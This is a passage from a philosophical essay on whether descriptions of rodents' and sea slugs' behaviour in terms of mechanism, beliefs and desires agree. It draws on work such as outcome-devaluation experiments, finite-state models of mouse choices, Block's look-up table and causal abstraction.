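Conditions of this kind make an intentional description depend on mechanism, whether we prefer a sharp line or a gradual one. If physiologists found that a rat kept no separate record of what sugar was worth, Carruthers would have to withdraw the claim that it pressed because it wanted sugar, even if it pressed sensibly. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria have a similar consequence. Their tests use only behaviour, but are meant to establish that the animal's own psychological processes are rational. Damage to the rear dorsomedial striatum leaves rats pressing for food they no longer like, and on either view the damage is evidence about whether beliefs and desires still control the pressing. Someone who uses the intentional stance only to predict can ignore the damage until the rat does something unexpected.

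## How far one description determines the others

Someone who knew everything about a rat's mechanism could in principle work out how it would behave in any situation. But even a complete account of how the rat would behave is compatible with several mechanisms and several combinations of beliefs and desires.

### From mechanism to behaviour

A system's policy is the rule for how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences nobody has observed. A rat's lever presses in an extinction test are a small sample of its policy. The policy also covers what the rat would have done if the grain, rather than the sugar, had made it ill, or if the lever had kept delivering food. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) treats a policy as a rule that gives the probability of each possible current output and, once an output and an input have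 occurred, the rule for everything that follows. The output can't depend on inputs that haven't arrived yet.

To see why the mechanism fixes the policy, suppose we have a complete list of the internal states a rat can be in. Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, need only three sets of probabilities to describe such a mechanism. These are ρ(m), the probability that it starts in state m, π(a | m), the probability that it performs action a in that state, and g(m′ | m, a, y), the probability that it moves to state m′ after action a and observation y. For any sequence of observations, the probability of a sequence of actions is then

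P(actions | observations) = Σ ρ(m₀) ∏ π(aₜ | mₜ) g(mₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ, yₜ),

where the product runs over the time steps and the sum over every possible sequence of internal states.

A hypothetical rat has two states. In one it likes sugar and presses on 82% of occasions, and in the other it rejects sugar and presses on 18%. A single illness moves it from liking to rejecting with probability 0.6. After the illness, the probability of a press is 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.18, or about 0.44. The probability of pressing on two occasions in a row, with no food in between, is 0.4 × 0.82² + 0.6 × 0.18², or about 0.29. That is more than 0.44², because a rat that has pressed once probably still likes sugar. If all the probabilities in the mechanism were 0 or 1, we could predict the presses themselves.

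Philosophers say that a higher level supervenes on a lower one when nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower. A rat's policy supervenes on its mechanism, so two rats with identical mechanisms must have the same policy. They may still behave differently, because different things happen to them or by chance.

A description of an agent's mechanism determines its behaviour only if the description is complete. We can't infer anything about how often a rat presses from a cached value of 0.5 for pressing unless we also know the rule that converts values into actions, and the rat's muscles must work too. The inputs must also include everything that affects the rat, such as lithium chloride, whether or not the rat senses it.

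An agent's higher-level states and behaviour don't determine its mechanism, because different mechanisms can underlie the same state or behaviour, a possibility known as multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s by arguing that an octopus might feel pain even though its brain is very unlike ours.

Nicoletti and Celani recovered a mechanism from a simulated agent's behaviour, but it differed from the one they had given the agent. At each step the agent took action A, which earned it a random digit from 0 to 4, or action B, which earned it one from 6 to 9. It chose its first action at random. After that it added each digit to a running total and chose A if the total was even and B if it was odd. From 50 records of 100 steps each, their method recovered a mechanism with only three states and no running total. One state produces the random first choice, and the other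 two correspond to A and B. The mechanism switches between those two whenever an odd digit arrives.

The two mechanisms have the same policy for sequences of any length, so no series of digits could show whether a system keeps a total. Other evidence might, since adding may take longer than switching, and a real counter would eventually run out of room. But a policy of this kind includes only what the agent does at each step, not how long the step takes or what happens when someone damages the agent.

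### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme case of multiple realisability to argue against a behaviourist definition of intelligence. The definition counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. Requiring a capacity excludes a machine that gets through one conversation by luck.

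Block starts from the premise that a conversation of limited length, typed at a limited speed, can take only a finite number of forms, so the number in which one party makes sense throughout is also finite. Suppose programmers write all of these and store them in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that sentence and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on.

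The next premise is that this machine has the capacity in the definition, since it has a sensible reply to anything. Block claims that the machine is not intelligent, because it only looks up its replies, and the intelligence in them belongs to the programmers. He concludes that the definition is wrong, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The most common reply is that nobody could build the machine, because there are far too many conversations to store. Block answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim need only be possible in principle. That answer works against a definition of intelligence, but not against someone who merely treats good conversation as evidence of intelligence, since evidence only has to rule out machines that could actually exist. Stuart Shieber developed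 this point in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). If we assume that the machine fits inside the universe, a conversation of ordinary length is enough to rule out that the machine is using a stored list.

Other critics object that the intelligence of every programmed machine belongs to its programmers. Block thought his machine was a special case because its programmers had considered every reply in advance. A program that could learn or solve new problems would produce replies its programmers had never thought of. A determined behaviourist can also insist that anything able to give such replies is intelligent, however it works. This position is consistent, though most people find it hard to accept once they know how the machine produces its replies.

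The example can be applied to a rat without settling what intelligence is. A hypothetical mechanical rat stores a table that lists, for every possible sequence of events, including lever presses, pellets and illnesses, the probability that it will press now. This table implements the behaviourist's function of stimulus and complete history. The probability is low if the lever has produced sugar and sugar has then been followed by illness, but high if the illness followed grain instead. The rat would pass this devaluation test and also the test in which free pellets make pressing pointless, so it would meet both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. Yet it has no separate record of what pressing produces or of what a pellet is worth.

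Nicoletti and Celani note that a mechanism with discrete states can imitate any agent for T steps, but that it may need about (A × Y)ᵀ states, where A is the number of possible actions and Y the number of possible observations. Suppose that once a second a rat either presses a lever or doesn't, and a pellet either arrives or doesn't, which makes four combinations per step. Imitating a minute of this behaviour would need about 10³⁶ states, and a little over two minutes would need about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real rat works this way, so any inference from behaviour to mechanism must depend heavily on some assumption about size, memory or economy.

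### What a mouse's choices reveal about its mechanism

Nicoletti and Celani make such an assumption by looking for the smallest mechanism that fits. They applied their method to 159 sequences of choices by mice that could get water from either of two side ports. One port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, with a 2% chance after each trial that the ports would swap probabilities. Nothing signalled a swap, so the mice had to detect it from their rewards.

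Their models are finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of internal states, a probability of each action in each state, and probabilities of moving between states after each action and its result. They fitted controllers of various sizes to 126 of the sequences and tested them on the other 33. The number of parameters rises quickly with size, from 22 for two states to 76 for four and 430 for ten, so limited data are enough to fit only a small controller.

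Predictions improved markedly when the controller had four states instead of two, but very little with more. With four states, it closely reproduced how often mice chose the better port and how often they changed ports after a swap. In one outer state it nearly always chooses left, and in the other it nearly always chooses right. In the two middle states, it leans to one side but sometimes tries the other. A reward moves the controller towards one of the outer states, and a failure moves it towards the middle. Each middle state becomes active after a swap in one direction. When Nicoletti and Celani allowed many more states, some became disconnected and made no difference to the choices.

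The data support about four states. That is how many are needed to reproduce the mouse's choices, and it doesn't measure how many parts the mouse's brain has. A larger set of sequences, or a more detailed record that included hesitations, might justify more states. Nicoletti and Celani suggest recording from neurons in individual animals to see whether anything there corresponds to the states.

Their analysis of another experiment shows why that check is needed. Rats heard a mixture of clicks from the left and right and got water for turning to the side with more of them. Four states were enough to reproduce their choices fairly closely, and two of these only carried out the final turn. While listening, the controller is in either a "left" state or a "right" state. A right click moves it from left to right with probability ε, which was about 0.21, and a left click does the opposite. Let φ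 be the probability of being in the right state minus the probability of being in the left one. After each click,

φ ← (1 − ε)φ + εy,

where y is 1 for a right click and −1 for a left click. If φ starts at 0, one right click raises it to 0.21, which means a 60.5% chance of turning right. A second raises it to about 0.38, and a left click then lowers it to about 0.09.

The same equation also describes a rat that keeps a running average of the clicks, weighted towards recent ones, and turns right with a probability that depends on that average. The rat makes only one turn in each trial, so we can't tell from its turns whether it stored a graded average or jumped at random between two states. Adding a fifth state improved the fit a little and turned the equations into those of another familiar model, in which evidence for each side suppresses evidence for the other.

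Researchers can also start with two specific mechanisms and ask which fits better. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) did this for mice that chose between two levers, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 10%. The reward rates swapped after the mouse had chosen the better lever between 10 and 32 times. A value learner stores a value for each lever and updates only the value of the one it has just pressed. A mouse that infers a hidden state instead tracks the probability that the left lever is currently the better one.

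Suppose such a mouse thinks the chances are even and then presses the left lever. If it gets a reward, the probability that left is the good lever rises to 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.875. If it gets nothing, the probability falls to 0.25. Either result also changes what it should expect from the right lever, which it hasn't touched. After the reward, it expects the right lever to pay 17.5% of the time, and after the failure, 55%. A reward from the right lever on the next trial should therefore surprise it much more in the first case. For the value learner, the reward should be equally surprising in both. (This leaves out the small chance of a swap between trials.)

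Mice's choices fitted hidden-state inference better, even after a penalty for each model's number of adjustable parameters. When a mouse switched levers and got a reward, the dopamine response in its nucleus accumbens depended on whether its last press on the other lever had been rewarded, which is also expected if the mouse was inferring a hidden state.

This seems to conflict with a result from Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*. In a similar task, they found that theoretical, algorithmic and descriptive models of the mice's choices were equivalent. One was a regression that predicts the next choice from earlier choices and rewards. Let x be 1 on a trial when the left port pays, −1 when the right port pays and 0 when the mouse gets nothing, and suppose that the weight of a trial shrinks by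 a constant factor k for each trial further back. The evidence for choosing left is then

sₜ = xₜ + kxₜ₋₁ + k²xₜ₋₂ + …

Everything after the first term is k times the previous trial's total, so we can write sₜ = xₜ + ksₜ₋₁. The two equations always give the same answer, but the first is a weighted sum of past events, which a behaviourist could accept as it stands, while the second looks like a mechanism that stores one number and updates it.

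Beron and colleagues wrote the regression, a form of value learning and a form of hidden-state inference in forms that matched mathematically. The match depended on details such as an added tendency to repeat the previous choice. Theoretically optimal inference, which lacks that tendency, didn't describe the mice's choices well.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "value learning" covers more than one equation. Mishchanchuk and colleagues could separate their two main models because their value learner changes one value at a time. A value learner that adjusts both values after every press behaves much more like a mouse that infers a hidden state, and they also examined several such variants. A better fit shows which of the fitted equations comes closer to the mouse's choices, but it doesn't rule out every mechanism of the worse-fitting kind.

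Lesions add evidence that choices can't provide. When Mishchanchuk and colleagues destroyed cells on both sides of the ventral hippocampus, the mice earned less, and their choices fitted hidden-state inference less well and value learning better. When they destroyed cells on one side only, the mice behaved normally in the task, presumably because the other side was enough, but dopamine on the damaged side no longer reflected the hidden state. Multiple realisability can therefore occur within a single species, with different mechanisms producing the same behaviour.

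All these comparisons assume that an animal uses a single strategy. Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, tested that assumption by training mice to turn a wheel left or right. Every turn in the correct direction earned a reward, and the correct direction switched after at least 15 to 25 trials. A mouse that repeated every rewarded choice and switched after every unrewarded one would have been right about 95% of the time, but after 30 sessions the mice averaged 62%.

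For 20 of the 21 mice, performance varied more from one block of trials to the next than a single strategy could explain. Le and colleagues fitted models in which a mouse moves between different strategies for responding to a swap, and the best model for each mouse had between two and six of them. Some resembled slow value learning and others resembled hidden-state inference. A single mechanism fitted to a whole session may therefore average over several strategies and describe one that the mouse never used. But a model with several strategies is also more flexible than a model with one, so the extra variation need not mean that the mouse has several separate mechanisms. One mechanism whose settings drift could produce some of it.

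### Trading belief against desire

Suppose we know that a rat acts on beliefs and desires, and we want to find out which ones. Let its belief be the probability it assigns to getting a pellet if it presses, and its desire be the value it places on a pellet, where getting nothing has a value of 0. As in a planning system, the value of pressing is the belief multiplied by the desire. A rat with a belief of 0.9 and a desire of 1 gives pressing a value of 0.9, and so does a rat with a belief of 0.45 and a desire of 2. The two rats will make the same choice between pressing and any alternative with a fixed value.

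Other situations can separate the two rats, though not all of them do:

| Situation | Belief 0.9, desire 1 | Belief 0.45, desire 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing for a pellet | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Taking a pellet that is already in front of the rat | 1 | 2 |
| Pressing, if each unrewarded press brings a shock worth −1 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Pressing, after illness lowers a pellet's worth to −1 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Pressing, after illness turns a pellet's worth from positive to equally negative | −0.9 | −0.9 |

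The free pellet is the most useful of these, because the rat doesn't have to believe anything about the lever to take it. We could measure how much water the rat will give up for a free pellet and for the chance to press once. If it gives up ten drops for the free pellet and nine for the press, its belief is 0.9. If it gives up only four and a half for the press, its belief is 0.45. The absolute size of its desires cancels out, but we still have to assume that ten drops are worth ten times as much to the rat as one, and that pressing takes no effort.

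Outcome devaluation is less useful for this purpose. Both rats will press less after illness, and whether the size of the drop differs between them depends on exactly how the illness changes a pellet's value. So this test for desire doesn't measure the strength of either the desire or the belief.

Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, we can represent them by probabilities and values, or by values alone when the probabilities are given. In the best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the agent ranks lotteries with stated odds, and this ranking determines the values except for the choice of zero and unit. This requires telling the agent the odds, which we can't do with a rat. McGregor and colleagues point out that such theorems start from preferences, whereas an observer starts from behaviour and can infer preferences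 from it only if they already know the agent's beliefs.

### Every policy has some goal and some beliefs

McGregor and colleagues consider an observer who knows a system's whole policy and may attribute any beliefs and any goal to it. They combine these beliefs and this goal in a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and registers at each step whether the system has succeeded. It need not resemble the real environment, since it represents what the system supposedly believes. The system's goal is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once, although it may never find out whether it has. If no other policy would do better in that environment, the observer may describe the system as having those beliefs and that goal.

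On these terms every system has at least one goal and set of beliefs, although they may be trivial. In an environment where success is impossible, all policies do equally well, so all of them are optimal. A rat, a thermostat and a stone could each count as doing its best in a hopeless situation. Because this attribution fits any behaviour, it doesn't explain why a system behaves one way rather than another.

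A stricter requirement is that the policy be the only optimal one, so that the beliefs and goal specify exactly what the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that deterministic policies, and only those, can meet this requirement. For any deterministic policy, we can construct an environment in which the system can no longer succeed if it ever departs from the policy.

A policy that involves chance can't be the only best one. Suppose a rat presses 82% of the time, and that it would succeed with probability 0.9 if it pressed and 0.4 if it didn't. Its overall chance of success is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.4, or 0.81, so it would do better to press every time. Pressing only some of the time would be among the best policies only if pressing and not pressing had the same chance of success, and then pressing every time would be just as good.

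The proof assumes that the system could have followed any policy. If its memory is limited, it can do better by acting at random. In a well-known puzzle, a driver has to leave the road at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he has one chance in four of taking the second. So a rat with a poor memory might be acting as well as it can when it presses at random, and then a goal and beliefs might specify a policy that isn't deterministic.

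Without limits on memory and the like, requiring beliefs to change sensibly over time does not narrow the choice of beliefs, because McGregor and colleagues show that the requirement can always be met. If a set of beliefs and a goal fit a system now, an updated version will fit it after the next step, though many other attributions will fit it too. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose that a first step leads either to success and room X, or to failure and room Y, and that the rooms look identical. In room X action A would bring a second success, and in room Y action B would bring a first. Even if 90% of agents end up in room X, an agent that needs to succeed only once should choose B, because in room X it has nothing left to gain.

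This result is a serious problem for identifying believers by checking whether their behaviour suits some goal. The overtrained rat that presses for pellets it won't eat fails the test for desire, yet its behaviour perfectly suits the goal of pressing that lever in that chamber. McGregor and colleagues doubt that goals tailored to the behaviour in this way would often be useful, and acknowledge that their framework can't yet be used to tell which attributions are better. It also can't distinguish beliefs that amount to the same fact, such as that a jar contains seven biscuits and that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Bennett's restrictions on attributions, and Heyes and Dickinson's, are therefore very important.

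### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning involves a simpler version of the problem. Researchers try to infer what an agent finds rewarding from its policy or its observed behaviour. They usually assume that they know how the environment works, so only the rewards are unknown. McGregor and colleagues note that the problem is underspecified even then.

If every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal, just as in the hopeless environment. Different rewards that are less trivial can also lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a rat gets a reward of 1 for eating a pellet. We could say instead that it gets 0.4 when the pellet drops into the tray, 0.6 when it eats the pellet, and −0.4 if someone removes the pellet first. The total is still 1 if the rat eats and 0 if it doesn't, so the rat will make the same choices. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell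 gave a general recipe for changes of this kind in 1999.

Other differences in what an agent finds rewarding show up in its behaviour only when the situation changes. While pressing a lever delivers pellets as usual, a rat that finds the click of the pellet dispenser rewarding will behave like one that presses for the pellet. After the pellets have made both rats ill, the first should keep pressing for the click, while the second should press less.

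The extinction test shows how a method can go wrong if it assumes that the agent knows its environment. If we assumed that the control rats knew the lever no longer worked, we would have to infer that they enjoyed pressing it, or enjoyed something else that came with pressing, and we would miss their false belief about the lever. We can't infer even the rewards correctly without knowing what the rats believe, which depends on what happened during training.

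### Beliefs defined by what has come in

One can define an agent's beliefs by its history and infer only its desires and intentions from its behaviour. *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions* (Jonker, Treur and de Vries, 2002) defines belief entirely by inputs, which may be observations or messages from other agents. An agent believes a fact at a certain time if it has received input that the fact is true and has not since received input that it is false. On this definition, a rat that saw a pellet in the tray a minute ago, and has not seen the tray empty since, believes there is a pellet in the tray, whether or not it acts on that belief.

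Jonker and colleagues define intentions by how they connect such beliefs with actions. An intention to perform an action is any condition on the agent's history that meets two requirements. If the condition holds and the agent believes it has an opportunity, the action must follow. Whenever the action occurs, the condition and the belief must have come first. Desires relate to intentions as intentions relate to actions, except that the agent must believe it has an additional reason instead of an opportunity.

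Jonker and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that sometimes has food in front of it and sometimes has a screen in the way. In three of four short records it eventually eats. In the fourth it doesn't, although at the end the food is there and the screen is gone. They find that the animal desires food when food it has seen before is absent, and intends to eat when it can see food and has previously seen food disappear. But there are only four records, and they also fit a simpler rule that doesn't require the animal to have seen food disappear, because it ate in exactly those cases where it had seen food in either of the first two periods.

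Jonker and colleagues assume that agents are deterministic, so that two copies of the same agent with the same history of inputs will be in the same internal state. This assumption is reasonable for the software agents they had in mind, and without it the search for a condition on past inputs is likely to fail. It excludes any agent whose state depends partly on chance, such as the imaginary rat with only a 60% chance of being put off sugar by one illness. An observer must also know in advance what counts as the agent's inputs and actions, and Jonker and colleagues recognise that this is often hard to decide.

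Jonker and colleagues' definition of belief excludes more. Under it, an agent can't forget, can't be born with a belief, and can't reach one by inference unless some input also states it. If its inputs are always correct, it can't hold contradictory beliefs, and it can be wrong only when the world has changed without its noticing. They present these restrictions as simplifications that others can replace, for instance by allowing for unreliable senses.

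Some replacement is certainly necessary for a belief about the lever. Suppose each rewarded press counts as input that pressing brings sugar, and each unrewarded press as input that it doesn't. By the end of training in the 1981 experiment, only about one press in nine was rewarded. By this definition, the rats would have lost the belief whenever a press went unrewarded and regained it with each pellet. In the extinction test, the control rats would have lost it for good after one press, yet they went on pressing. A suitable definition would have to let belief grow and fade gradually, as the planning system's estimate of the chance of a pellet does. We would then need to know how fast belief changes in a given rat, which the list of inputs doesn't include.

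## What it takes for two descriptions to agree

A description of a rat's mechanism and a description of its beliefs and desires can agree in weaker or stronger senses. In the weakest sense, predictive agreement, both descriptions predict the recorded behaviour. A rat whose planning system gives a high value to pressing a lever will press it, and so will a rat that wants sugar and believes that pressing brings it. But a habitual rat, with only a high cached value for pressing, will press too. Observers can't distinguish it from a planning rat by this standard until they test whether it still presses after the sugar has been made unappealing.

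Interventional agreement requires the two descriptions to keep predicting the same behaviour after someone changes the rat. A change to the mechanism, such as lowering the stored value of sugar, must match a change in what the rat believes or wants, and both changes must have the same effect on its pressing.

For two descriptions to agree in content, the causes and effects of the inner state should also fit the content we give it. Suppose that any sweet food could produce the state, and that the state made the rat work for any sweet food. The state would explain the rat's presses in an experiment that used only sugar, but we would be wrong to call it a belief about sugar pellets in particular.

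### Two routes to one answer

Computer scientists and philosophers have formalised interventional agreement as causal abstraction. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) start from the question of whether a model of beliefs, desires and intentions is faithful to a model of neurons. They write each description as a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation giving each one's value in terms of the others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

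Comparing two models takes two translations. One, τ, turns each complete state of the lower-level model into a state of the higher-level one. The other, ω, turns each intervention on the lower-level model into an intervention on the higher-level one. The models agree if, for all circumstances u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

M_L(u, i) is the state that the lower-level model reaches in circumstances u after intervention i, M_H gives the corresponding state for the higher-level model, and τ_U translates the circumstances. On the left, we change the mechanism, let it run and translate the result upward. On the right, we translate the circumstances first and then make the matching change in the higher-level model. Both sides must give the same higher-level state. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same equation to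 define when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a neural network.

Some changes at the lower level need no counterpart at the higher level. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, whose votes depend on which of two advertisements a campaign runs. The higher-level model keeps only each group's total. Running a different advertisement makes sense in both models, but it isn't clear which change to the totals should match a change in one person's vote. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) similarly notes that some lower-level interventions change a higher-level variable only partially. If a thousand cells together stored the worth of sugar, silencing one of them might match no particular change in what the rat wants.

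### The condition applied to a planning rat

The planning rat stores P, the probability that pressing brings a pellet, and U, the pellet's current worth. The value of pressing is P × U. As before, the rat converts this value into a chance of pressing.

The higher-level model needs only three yes-or-no variables: whether the rat believes that pressing brings pellets, whether it wants pellets, and whether it favours pressing, meaning that it presses more than half the time. In this model, the rat favours pressing if it has both the belief and the desire. To translate the lower-level model into this one, we count the rat as having the belief if P is above zero and the desire if U is above zero.

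Training leaves P at 0.5 and U at 1. The table follows both routes for four cases:

| Change to the mechanism | Value of pressing | Chance of pressing | Matching change | Prediction from belief and desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 82% | None | Favours pressing |
| U falls to −1 | −0.5 | 18% | Rat loses the desire | Doesn't favour pressing |
| P falls to 0 | 0 | 50% | Rat loses the belief | Doesn't favour pressing |
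| Both | 0 | 50% | Rat loses both | Doesn't favour pressing |

The second row is outcome devaluation. The two routes agree in this case and every other, because P can't be negative, so P × U is positive only when P and U are both positive.

The match is exact partly because the threshold for belief is low. If we counted the rat as believing only when P was at least 0.2, a rat with P at 0.1 and U at 1 would press 57% of the time without the belief, and the routes would disagree. We could avoid thresholds by setting degrees of belief and desire equal to P and U, but then the intentional description would only rename the planning system's two numbers.

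Another option is to accept an imperfect match and measure it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a measure from research on neural networks, the share of matched interventions that have equivalent effects in the two models. But the score depends on which interventions the researcher tries. A habitual rat would score well on a hundred interventions if only one of them changed the food.

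We also can't simplify the higher-level model as much as we like. Beckers and Halpern warn against adding variables together when different settings with the same total lead to different outcomes. Multiplying variables can cause the same problem. If we multiplied belief and desire to get a single "motivation to press", two rats with the same motivation would look alike, although they could value a free pellet differently.

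### The condition applied to a habitual rat

After long training, the habitual rat has a cached value of 0.5 for pressing and a separate tendency to eat or refuse pellets. We might say that it believes pressing brings pellets if the cached value is positive, and that it wants pellets if it eats them.

Illness then makes the rat refuse pellets, but the cached value stays at 0.5 and the rat still presses 82% of the time. If we translate this result into the higher-level model, the rat favours pressing although it doesn't want pellets. If we instead translate before the illness and then remove the desire for pellets, the higher-level model predicts that the rat won't favour pressing. The two results differ, so the habitual rat fails the condition under devaluation.

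A defender of the intentional description could change the translation to infer the desire from the cached value. Illness doesn't change that value, so the rat would still count as wanting pellets, and both routes would predict that it presses. But the rat would then want pellets that it refuses to eat. The belief and the desire would also depend on the same number, so no state of the mechanism would correspond to a rat that has the belief without the desire. Beckers and Halpern exclude such translations by requiring every state of the higher-level model to correspond to some state of the lower-level one.

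The mechanism doesn't match this higher-level description, but it would match one in which the rat has a habit of pressing and a separate dislike of pellets.

No real experiment sets U to −1 directly. Adams and Dickinson changed it by making rats ill, so their result is evidence about interventional agreement only if the illness changed the value of one food and nothing else that affects pressing. The main reason to accept this is that the control rats were just as ill.

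### Aplysia in three descriptions

The sea slug *Aplysia* has a nervous system so simple that researchers can write out its behaviour, its mechanism and the content of an inner state. A shock to the tail makes the slug contract, but a light touch on its siphon, a spout it uses to expel water, at first does not. If several touches are each followed by a shock, the slug learns, by classical conditioning, to contract at a touch alone. In *Developing Higher-Level Cognitive Theories by Reduction*, Bosse, Jonker and Treur (2006) describe a simplified version of this process in all three ways.

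The behavioural rule is that the slug contracts when touched if a shock directly followed a touch on three earlier occasions. This rule does not describe anything inside the animal.

The mechanism is a set of causal rules. Touch and shock each produce a sensory state. A stored strength starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 each time the two sensory states occur together, until it reaches 0.75. A touch prepares the slug to contract only if the strength is above 0.6, whereas a shock always does. Applied to an invented series of events, the rules give this history:

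| Event | Strength afterwards | Does the slug contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | 0 | No |
| Touch, then shock | 0.25 | Yes, at the shock |
| Touch, then shock | 0.5 | Yes, at the shock |
| Touch | 0.5 | No |
| Touch, then shock | 0.75 | Yes, at the shock |
| Touch | 0.75 | Yes |

Bosse and colleagues match most of these states to neurons. One sensory neuron responds to the shock and another to the touch, and a motor neuron produces the contraction. The stored strength corresponds to the synapse between the touch neuron and the motor neuron. The shock also activates an interneuron, a cell that connects other neurons. When the interneuron and the touch neuron are active together, the synapse releases more transmitter from then on. Nothing in the causal rules corresponds to the interneuron, so even this small mechanism has a coarser and a finer description.

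The third description assigns content to the state in which the strength is 0.75. Its content about the past is that a shock has followed a touch three times, and its content about the future is that the slug will contract when touched. Bosse and colleagues relate the state to the past and future because the slug stays in it whether or not anything is touching the slug, so the state doesn't correlate with anything in the slug's present surroundings. *Representational Content and the Reciprocal Interplay of Agent and Environment* argues that correlation also fails to determine content when an agent and its environment constantly affect each other, and uses relations over time in that case too.

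Unlike the description of the rat, this one includes no desire. The slug's stored strength leads to only one response, so it wouldn't count as a belief on most philosophical accounts. But it is a state with content, and we can ask whether that content is right.

### Checking the content against simulated histories

To check the proposed content, Bosse and colleagues first turn it into an exact claim about time. Whenever the strength is 0.75, a shock must have followed a touch on three earlier occasions, and whenever there have been three such occasions, the strength must afterwards reach 0.75.

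*An Integrative Modelling Approach for Simulation and Analysis of Adaptive Agents* (Bosse, Jonker and Treur, 2006) describes the next steps. A program runs the causal rules forward from a schedule of events and records the slug's state at every moment, much as in the table. Another program then searches these simulated histories for a moment when the claim is false. If the claim were that a strength of 0.75 means only two pairings, the search would find a violation after the second pairing, when the strength is still 0.5.

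Searching sample histories can show that a content is wrong but can't prove that it is right, because an unchecked history might contradict it. Bosse and colleagues therefore also used a model checker, software that examines every possible run of a finite model. They report that the causal rules logically entail both the behavioural rule and the contents. The three descriptions therefore agree in every history this model allows.

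The formula for the forward-looking content can give the wrong strength. Under the formula, if there is at least one future touch and every future touch leads to a contraction, the strength is already 0.75. But a slug at the start of training that will be shocked after every future touch will contract each time because of the shocks, even though its strength is 0. The content should concern what the slug would do if something touched it and no shock followed, even if that never happens. A record of one life, simulated or real, doesn't always contain that information.

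The backward-looking content works because strength in the model never falls. Real conditioning usually fades if the animal keeps getting the signal without the shock, and the content would then also have to include the touches that no shock followed.

A model can also fit the circuit and still get the behaviour wrong. In *Study of Classical Conditioning in Aplysia Through the Implementation of Computational Models*, Santos, Porto and colleagues programmed two models based on the same *Aplysia* circuit, one by Mark Gluck and Richard Thompson and the other by Robert Hawkins. Hawkins's model reproduced more of the slug's behaviour, including forms of learning that don't involve pairing two stimuli. It represented some of the chemistry inside the cells, but it treated most of those processes as linear and included only one cause of the fading of a repeated response, although others were known.

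The two models also differ in a way that affects which beliefs we can attribute to the slug. In Hawkins's model, the interneuron only strengthens synapses. In Gluck and Thompson's, it can also excite the motor neuron, so a touch can cause a contraction by two routes. The direct route stores a link from touch to response, and the route through the interneuron stores a link from touch to shock. Someone watching a trained slug might say that it expects a shock. Only a link from touch to shock would support that description, but the slug's contractions look the same with either link.

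### A cue for disgusting salt

Rats provide a harder test, because an experimenter can put them in a bodily state they have never been in. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge did this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They taught rats that when one metal lever slid into the chamber, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would flow into their mouths. Another lever signalled sugar solution. The rats received the solutions whatever they did. The rats approached the sugar lever and kept away from the salt lever.

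Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, which creates a strong appetite for salt. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never experience this state, because their food contains plenty of salt. The experimenters presented the levers again without delivering any solution. The first time the rats encountered the salt lever in this state, they approached and gnawed it, although the salt solution had tasted disgusting every time they had received it.

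The architectural description needs the largest change if it consists of a cached value. Suppose training left the salt lever with a value of −1. Sodium depletion provides no new experience of the lever or the salt, so the value should stay at −1 and the rat should keep away. Multiplying the stored value by appetite doesn't help, because −1 times any positive number is still negative. But suppose the rat instead stores the fact that the lever predicts salt, and salt is worth −1 to a rat with enough sodium and 1 to a depleted rat. Then the lever's value changes from −1 to 1 as soon as the rat is depleted.

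Psychologists had proposed something similar long before. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits Dalbir Bindra with the idea that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate, and Frederick Toates with the idea that this power depends on the animal's current bodily state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* likewise interprets the salt findings as fitting a theory in which bodily state changes the effect of a learned association without further learning.

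Recordings from dopamine cells support the claim that the value of salt itself can switch between negative and positive. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the cells' activity fell below its usual level when rats with enough sodium tasted salt. In sodium-depleted rats, the taste produced larger peaks than the experimenters had seen for sugar. But these rats were tasting the salt, so the recordings don't explain how Robinson and Berridge's depleted rats came to approach the lever before tasting salt in that state.

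A behaviourist description can still hold if it includes the rat's sodium level, which an experimenter can measure. Its rule might be that an animal approaches a signal for a substance whenever it is in a bodily state in which animals accept that substance. This rule is about observable things, but nobody could have derived it from these rats' earlier responses to the lever. Like the rule for devaluation, it depends on which substance the signal used to precede.

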